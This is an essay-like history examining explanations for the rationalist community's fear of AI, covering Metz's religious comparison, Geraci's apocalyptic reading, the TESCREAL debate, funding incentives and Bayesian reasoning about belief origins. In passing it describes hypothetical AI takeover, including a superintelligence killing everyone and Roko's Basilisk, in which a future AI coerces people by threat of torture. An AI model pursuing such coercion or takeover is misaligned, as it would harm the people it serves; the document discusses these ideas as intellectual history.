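Cade Metz's first long article about the rationalists, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", was published in the New York Times in February 2021 and was about Scott Alexander's blog Slate Star Codex. In *A grand anticlimax*, Aaronson (2021) read the article's thesis as being that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. Aaronson, a computer scientist who knows many rationalists, agreed in one sense, since people who learn to think for themselves will sometimes think bad things. Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit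 Piece on Slate Star Codex Says* objected that the article's title made Alexander sound like someone who flatters venture capitalists. Many rationalists had already stopped trusting Metz, because Alexander had taken his blog down in 2020 after learning that the Times planned to print his real name.

Yudkowsky wanted to build a superintelligence years before he took Bayesian reasoning seriously, so rationalism was not the "gateway drug" that led him to the subject. Some readers of the Sequences may have learned the reasoning first and come to their beliefs about superintelligence through it.

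Metz made the religious comparison directly in "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", published on 4 August 2025. The article was about Lighthaven, the rationalists' campus in Berkeley, and their winter festival, the Secular Solstice. Eight days later, in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting*, Davis asked why Metz had called the members' concerns about AI "near-religious" and had described their case in his audio commentary as "an argument based on faith".

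Metz answered that nobody knows how to get from today's technology to a machine that could destroy humanity, so believers have to make a leap. Davis said that Metz could fairly have reported that experts reject the argument, or that its supporters are dishonest or fooling themselves, but that calling it faith was a different claim. As evidence that believers had reasons, Davis cited a finding by the research group METR that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete was doubling about every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop, and that METR had also found that AI tools slowed programmers down. This trend has not stopped so far, and in January 2026 METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days.

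Metz is right that the prediction goes beyond the evidence, but so does the prediction that machines will never become that capable. To show that the belief rests on faith, he would need evidence that believers hold on to it whatever they learn, and he offered none in the interview. One commenter on the interview added that many Times readers are religious and may not take "near-religious" as an insult.

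Metz's better defence is that members make the comparison themselves. In the October transcript that Davis published, Davis says Vassar had been trying to create saner people in 2009, "rather than the doomsday cult it turned into". Taylor remembered people talking around 2016 and 2017 about modifying their own minds for a special mission to save the world. She said one of two leading figures had told her humanity would have no chance without Yudkowsky personally, but she wasn't sure which of them it was.

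Metz also pointed to people who had taken such beliefs to extremes, including Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive and donor whose exchange collapsed in 2022, and the Zizians, a splinter group whose members the police suspect of involvement in four murders. Taylor thought the danger came from combining the belief that you have found something enormously important that almost everyone ignores with the belief that you should aim for the biggest effect you can have. Someone who believes both may do things that would look terrible if they turned out to be wrong.

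Davis accepted all of this as evidence about how members behave, but said that an outsider can also read the community's main text and check whether it appeals to experiments and reasoning or to divine revelation. Taylor compared the rationalists with the Mormons, who also have beliefs about space and the future of humanity. In her view, the difference is that only the rationalists offer their beliefs for academic debate on ordinary scientific premises. Metz answered that readers argue about what the Sequences mean, and Davis admitted that arguing over a canonical text is like religion.

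### Fear of death and visions of heaven

Greg Epstein, the humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, goes further than Metz by offering a cause. In *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*, he argues that people evolved religious patterns to cope with anxiety about life, death and the future, and that technology workers repeat them because they are afraid of dying too.

His evidence is a series of cases. Anthony Levandowski, a former Google engineer, registered a church called Way of the Future for the worship of a godhead based on AI. He closed it in 2021 and announced its revival in 2023. Lincoln Cannon, a Mormon transhumanist, told Epstein that the resurrection of the dead and the Singularity are "the same thing". Ray Kurzweil takes hundreds of pills and supplements a day in the hope of living until superintelligent machines arrive.

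None of these three is a leading rationalist. Epstein's main example from LessWrong is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment by the same Roko who had criticised Yudkowsky's account of his own past. In it, a future superintelligence wants to do as much good as possible. It could do more good if people built it sooner, so it might torture everyone who had known this and hadn't helped. The threat can only work on people who have heard of it, which makes the idea itself seem dangerous. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic. Epstein calls the scenario "AI hell", and it does resemble hell, but he gives no figure for how many people believed in it.

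Fear of death explains the hopes of Kurzweil and Cannon fairly well. It explains Yudkowsky's prediction less well, because he expects a machine to kill everyone, including him, with no afterlife. A different theory is that people want to matter. This may well keep some of them interested, since a coming doom gives the people who predict it an important role.

Tara Isabella Burton, who writes about modern religion, looks at what happened to people after they became rationalists. Her 2023 New Atlantis essay, *Rational Magic*, describes "postrationalists" who had tried to reason their way to a better life, found something missing and turned to ritual, mysticism and magic. In *Silicon Valley's Pseudo-Religious Awakening*, an extract published by Mosaic in 2023, she recalls attending a Secular Solstice in New York in 2018, where people lit battery-operated candles in a ceremony she compares to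 a Hanukkah without God.

Members held the first of these festivals in 2011, about nine years after Yudkowsky became afraid of superintelligence and five years after Overcoming Bias began, so the ritual can't be the source of the fear. It may still help keep the community together and make its beliefs feel more important.

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, has developed the religious comparison furthest. In the paper "Apocalyptic AI", Geraci (2008) identified three main elements in early Jewish and Christian apocalypses: the believer feels alienated in the present world, longs for a heavenly new one and expects to live there in a purified body. He found all three in popular books about robots and AI. His book of the same name (Geraci, 2010) developed the argument and traced the hope of uploading our minds and living eternally in a perfect world to these traditions. Geraci and Robinson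 say that Moravec and Kurzweil borrowed the structure of texts such as 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation.

Ancient apocalypses also share the idea that God has already decided how history will end. The table adds this idea to Geraci's three elements and compares all four with the views of Moravec and of Yudkowsky at two stages of his life.

| Element | Moravec | Yudkowsky in 1998 | Yudkowsky since late 2002 |
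|---|---|---|---|
| Alienation from the present world | The body limits the mind | History is worth hurrying through | Death is an enemy |
| A heavenly new world | Intelligent machines carry our culture on | Superintelligences do what is truly right | Possible, if people solve a very hard problem first |
| A new body | Uploading | Had hoped to become a superintelligence | Still hopes for radical enhancement |
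| A guaranteed good ending | Yes | Yes | No, the default is extinction |

Geraci's scheme fits Yudkowsky's early hope much better than the fear that replaced it. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council applies the scheme to more recent stories about AI, in which a period of upheaval has to come before a new Eden. Yudkowsky doesn't expect an Eden after the upheaval. Nor does his story have a last judgment to separate the saved from the damned, because in it the AI kills everyone. His best-known line on the subject, which gave Tom Chivers the title of a book, is that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else".

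A likeness alone also doesn't show that Moravec borrowed anything, because people who want to escape death and suffering may imagine similar things without having read one another. Letters, notes or childhood reading would be better evidence. Geraci's argument is strongest where transhumanists have themselves said that technology will keep the promises of religion, as Ben Goertzel did.

### The TESCREAL bundle

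The philosopher Émile Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru trace the same beliefs to the eugenics movement. In 2023 they introduced the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians think the Singularity is good and that people should help bring it about. Cosmists such as Goertzel expect humans to merge with technology. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, especially with charitable money. Gebru and Torres set out their full argument in "The TESCREAL Bundle", a 2024 article in the journal *First Monday*.

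Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Eugenicists wanted to improve the human species by controlling who had children.
2. Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist, popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957.
3. Later transhumanists kept the aim of creating better beings, and with it many of the eugenicists' prejudices.
4. The other six movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members, ideas and donors.
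5. These movements are behind the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what humans can.

Step 4 is largely right about the rationalists, since several of the first writers on Overcoming Bias had taken part in the extropians' debates. Step 5 also has some support. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI" and was critical in the decision to start the company. If Altman meant it, Yudkowsky's warnings helped start the race he wanted to prevent.

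Steps 2 and 3 are weaker. The extropians' posts are full of references to Drexler, Moravec and Vinge, and their use of a word that Huxley had used forty years earlier doesn't show that they learned anything from him. Torres has better evidence from the mailing list. In January 2023 Bostrom apologised for an email he had sent to the extropians in the 1990s, which contained a racial slur and claims about race and intelligence. So such opinions existed in the circle where much of this history took place. But the argument that a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous doesn't involve any claim about differences between groups of people, and Wiener made it without being a transhumanist.

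James Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied in 2023 with "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL". They said that Torres and Gebru had assembled a sinister movement out of loose associations and left out a long tradition of socialists and other left-wingers who wanted to use technology to transform human life. Hughes has a stake in this, since he founded the IEET with Bostrom, but his point about politics still seems right. If people on the left and the right have both been transhumanists, then transhumanism doesn't come with one set of political attitudes.

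Apolline Taillandier, a historian of political thought, treats the differences among transhumanists more carefully in a 2021 article whose title borrows "Staring into the Singularity" from Yudkowsky's first essay. She reads their predictions as political stories that draw on different liberal and libertarian ideas about progress. This helps to explain why extropians who trusted free markets readily believed that nobody needed to guide technology. By the same reasoning, Yudkowsky had to give up part of the extropians' politics, along with his theory of morality, before he could argue that technology needed guidance.

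Torres has changed sides too. According to Religion News Service, Torres left evangelical Christianity, found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole", and now calls themself an "ardent apostate". A former member knows things about a movement that outsiders don't, but one who took it up as a substitute for religion may overestimate how many others did the same.

The dispute became more hostile in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of Altman's home in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. The police arrested a 20-year-old man who had called himself an "AI safetyist" and cited Yudkowsky's influence. His parents and lawyer say he has a history of mental illness. Yudkowsky condemned the attack. Marc Andreessen, an investor who wants AI development to go faster, used the comparison with religion to hold his opponents responsible, blaming the "proselytizers of an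 apocalypse cult".

Torres groups Andreessen and Yudkowsky together. Torres thinks the accelerationists, who want AI as fast as possible, disagree with effective altruists only about timing, and that both want to spread an advanced civilisation across the galaxies. Ozy Brennan, a rationalist writer who asked in Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* whether the label is informative, finds this grouping dishonest. Brennan told Religion News Service that Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many people in AI safety expect it either to kill everyone or to make us immortal.

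Brennan also objects to Torres's claim that people like Yudkowsky favour human extinction, and calls Yudkowsky "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met". Their disagreement is partly about words. If everyone alive today uploaded their minds and lived for a million years, Brennan would say that nobody had died, while Torres would say that our species had gone extinct. The documents support Torres's description of Yudkowsky in 1998, when he was willing to accept human extinction, but not in 2008.

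The TESCREAL thesis has a serious problem as an explanation of the fear. If the same bundle of beliefs makes Andreessen want to hurry and Yudkowsky want to stop, then those beliefs don't help us predict which of the two someone will want. Yudkowsky wants to stop because he discovered that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. The thesis better explains why both men think AI matters more than almost anything else.

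Seth Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, called the thesis "highly polemical" and said it leaves out many other strands in the history of AI. He also complained that its inventors attack people who disagree with them on social media. Torres answered that a powerful and dangerous movement is a good reason to be upset. The thesis has spread anyway, and the 2026 documentary *Ghost in the Machine* covers it.

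Adam Becker, a science writer with a doctorate in astrophysics, tells a related story in *More Everything Forever* (2025). According to Farrell (2025), in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology*, the book begins with Yudkowsky's hopes for humanity, which include perfect health and immortality. Becker thinks billionaires like such futures because these visions turn growing their businesses into a moral duty. Unlike Epstein, he also argues that the predictions are wrong, for example because living on Mars would be far harder than its enthusiasts admit. These arguments apply no matter who made the predictions. But someone could reject the promises of Mars and immortality and still worry about a machine with bad goals.

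### Who paid for it?

In "Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety" (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton examined how AI safety produces its knowledge, looking at web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. A student might read a forum, get free advice to work on AI risk, enter an essay contest and then take a job that the same donors fund. The people who judge her work at each step mostly share its assumptions, so a belief can grow stronger without anyone lying.

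Karen Hao, a journalist who has covered OpenAI for years, puts more emphasis on power in *Empire of AI* (2025). She compares the AI companies to colonial empires that take other people's resources and labour in the name of progress. In her history of OpenAI, people who expected AGI to save the world fought with people who expected it to end the world. But both groups believed that AGI was coming and that the right people had to control it, a belief that was useful to a company that needed billions of dollars.

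Donors, charities and companies do have links to one another. Former OpenAI researchers, many with ties to effective altruism, founded Anthropic, and donors from the same movement were among its first backers. Religion News Service notes that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president and has since joined the company. It is often hard to say who belongs to the movement. Metz complained in October 2025 that everyone he talked to denied being part of it. He gave the example of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Metz said Amodei was about the 43rd person to sign an effective altruist giving pledge but now says he isn't an effective altruist.

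Some insiders have made the same criticism. Taylor's 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam" argued, in Davis's summary for Metz, that people have an incentive to invent reasons why AGI is near so that their own projects look important. This is more precise than the accusation of religion, and one could test it by comparing the timelines given by people whose salaries depend on a short timeline with those given by equally informed people whose salaries don't.

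Money for AI safety came too late to explain where the fear came from, however. In 2000 Brian Atkins was paying the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence, not to warn people about one, and large grants for AI safety came about fifteen years later. Those grants can explain why there are now so many researchers, and perhaps why those researchers agree as much as they do. But not all of the funding rewards agreement. The contest that Bates entered with his low estimate of the risk offered prizes for changing the funders' estimate in either direction. Much more money than the grants provide now depends on people not being too afraid of AI.

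### Writers who took the arguments seriously

Sam Frank's "Come With Us If You Want to Live", a long article in Harper's in January 2015, was one of the first portraits of the community in a major magazine. Its subtitle referred to the "apocalyptic libertarians of Silicon Valley", but Frank was more curious than hostile. He spent time with Vassar and others and let them explain themselves. He wrote more about how it feels to meet people who think they may have to save the world than about whether it needs saving.

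Tom Chivers, a British science journalist, wrote the first book about the rationalists, *The AI Does Not Hate You* (2019). In a shorter history for UnHerd in 2020, he gave the same order of events as Vassar. Yudkowsky was already worried about AI. To explain why a machine's mind would differ from ours, he had to explain why human minds aren't rational, then what rational thought is, then the errors that separate the two. He once wrote about two dozen posts on natural selection in a month so that he could use an analogy in a single post about utility functions. The whole series came to about a million words.

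Chivers attributes the belief mainly to the argument. He says people who accept fairly uncontroversial premises can reason their way to AIs destroying the world. Many members describe their own experience this way, and it could easily be true. But it doesn't explain why so many others accepted similar premises without reaching the conclusion, or why these members were willing to read a million words in the first place.

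Chivers also thinks the rationalists have a record worth respecting. He points out that they were buying masks and preparing for Covid-19 while others were telling people to worry about flu instead. That is some evidence that they notice unusual dangers early, but it is only one success, and he was writing when it was fresh in people's minds. To judge the record fairly, we would need a list of every danger they took seriously, including the ones that came to nothing.

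In *Book Review*, the computer scientist Aaronson praised Chivers for judging the ideas "on a scale from true to false, rather than from quirky to offensive". He expected critics to say that Chivers understood the rationalists so well that he must secretly be one. Most of the other outsiders in this history have the opposite fault of describing how strange the rationalists are and leaving others to judge whether the danger is real.

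In the review, Aaronson also described how his own view of the community was changing. He had known Hanson since about 2004 and Yudkowsky since about 2006, but he didn't consider himself a rationalist. He thought worrying about paperclip machines distracted from climate change, and what he called the community's "cultier aspects" repelled him. He gave four reasons for moving closer to the community. Rationalists had defended him when strangers attacked him online, he admired Scott Alexander's writing, AI had made astonishing progress, and people who worked on AI risk had begun to publish papers that interested him.

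The first two reasons have nothing to do with whether AI is dangerous. Aaronson said so himself about the online attacks. A commenter told him that Aaronson had joined an intellectual movement partly because other people had been unkind to him. The other two reasons are evidence of a sort, and he treated them as such. He now thought that human-level AI might arrive in his lifetime, but he still didn't know whether it would threaten civilisation. In 2022 he went to work on AI safety at OpenAI for a while. His case suggests that friendship can bring someone into the community well before he accepts its main belief. Aaronson used the word "update", but Bayesian reasoning otherwise played little part in his case.

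### Was the danger obvious all along?

Vassar rejects the question all these writers try to answer. He told Metz that the danger has been obvious since people first told stories about machines that replace their makers, from the Sorcerer's Apprentice in ancient Greece to *Frankenstein* and the play that gave us the word "robot". On this view, every ten-year-old understands the danger, and only the people who don't worry about it need explaining.

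The stories contain more of the argument than one might expect. Lucian, who wrote in Greek in the second century, tells of an apprentice who enchants a pestle to fetch water and doesn't know how to make it stop. When he chops it in two, both halves fetch water. The pestle does exactly what it was told to do, which is what Wiener worried machines would do. In Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818), Victor Frankenstein destroys the mate he is making for his creature because their descendants might make human existence "precarious and full of terror". In Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.* (1920), the robots kill every human except one.

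But each story has only part of the modern argument. Lucian's magician comes home and stops the flood with a word. Frankenstein's creature becomes violent because people are cruel to him, and Čapek's robots rebel against their masters. None of these creations is far more intelligent than we are. A story's popularity also shows only that an idea is easy to imagine, since stories about vampires are popular too. Vassar more or less conceded this when he said that "obvious things can be false".

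The history is an even bigger problem for him. Yudkowsky and Hinton had both known about the idea of superintelligent machines for years before they became alarmed. If the danger were obvious to anyone who thinks about it, they should have seen it much sooner.

Thomas Moynihan, a British historian of ideas, argues in *X-Risk* (2020) that even the idea of human extinction is fairly new. Most earlier thinkers assumed that intelligent life was too valuable to disappear for good, or that it would always reappear somewhere else. People could take extinction seriously only after the 18th century, once they had learned from fossils that whole species vanish and had begun to accept that the universe doesn't protect what we value. Moynihan also distinguishes extinction from a religious apocalypse, which gives history its meaning, since extinction would leave nobody to find meaning in anything.

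This fits Yudkowsky's account of how he realised in late 2002 that nature could kill him. Moynihan has had ties to Bostrom's institute and clearly thinks that worrying about extinction is a sign of intellectual progress, so a critic might say he has written a flattering account of the movement's origins. His history also covers every kind of extinction, so it can explain why someone living after 1800 could worry that humanity might end, but not why a group of bloggers in 2006 worried most about AI.

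### Does it matter where a belief came from?

Even if Epstein is right that fear of death made people believe in superintelligence, it wouldn't follow that they are wrong. Philosophers call it the genetic fallacy to reject a claim because of where it came from. The German chemist August Kekulé said that he thought of the ring shape of the benzene molecule while dreaming of a snake biting its own tail, but chemists accept the ring because of experiments.

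Geraci comes close to this fallacy in *Engineering Prophecies* when he writes that the connections between religious and robotic prophecies "call into question the likelihood" of such machines. He also gives a better reason, which is that no apocalyptic vision has come true yet. If a certain kind of prediction has always failed, we should expect the next one to fail too.

A simple rule that Laplace proposed gives one way to gauge the strength of this argument. It puts the chance of success after *n* failures in a row at 1 in *n* + 2. After a hundred failed prophecies, the next would have about a 1% chance of coming true, which is low but still alarming if it predicts human extinction. However, the rule treats all prophecies as alike, and a prediction based on a dream isn't much like one based on how machines work. There is also an observation selection effect, because nobody could look back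 on a correct prediction that everyone would die. That effect doesn't help defend Kurzweil and Moravec, Geraci's actual targets, because they predicted a paradise that people would be alive to see.

Davis made a different mistake when he defended the belief. In his August email he told Metz that the right ideas about a new phenomenon are unlikely to resemble the fears and fantasies of old religions. But people have always wanted to be healthy and not to die, and inventors try to give people what they want. Vaccines, for example, prevent diseases that people used to pray to be spared. So the resemblance is very weak evidence either way. Davis made a stronger point when he said that it is a mistake to judge beliefs by the literary genre they seem to belong to.

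Where a belief came from matters when we are relying on the people who hold it. Suppose you think an AI catastrophe has a 5% chance, then learn that a group of clever people is convinced of it. You trust them, so you go up to 20%. Later you find out that they would have believed it whether or not it was true, because it met some emotional need. The likelihood ratio of their belief is then 1, and you should go back to 5%. You shouldn't go to zero, because their belief isn't evidence against a catastrophe either. And if you had checked their arguments and found them good, you would still have those arguments.

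It also matters when we count how many people are worried. Suppose one expert's alarm has a likelihood ratio of 2. If ten experts became alarmed independently, their ratios multiply to 1,024, which raises a 5% probability to about 98%. If nine of them trusted the tenth, the combined ratio is still 2, and the probability rises to just under 10%. Real cases lie in between. Most members of LessWrong learned the argument from Yudkowsky, so the agreement of a thousand of them may add little evidence to his own view. Hinton's adds more, because he reached his conclusion more independently.

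People who don't worry about AI have reasons of this kind too. The Oxford philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that he accepted a distinction between two kinds of truth, as most people who had studied at Oxford did, and that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because he couldn't see that his arguments were any better than the arguments made at Harvard. An investor in AI companies could ask whether his confidence that the machines will be safe has a similar origin, and a reporter could ask the same about his own views. When Davis asked Metz what made him want to write a book about these people, Metz answered that he looked at the world "through the lens of someone who works for The New York Times". He was still writing the book that October, and it doesn't seem to have come out yet.
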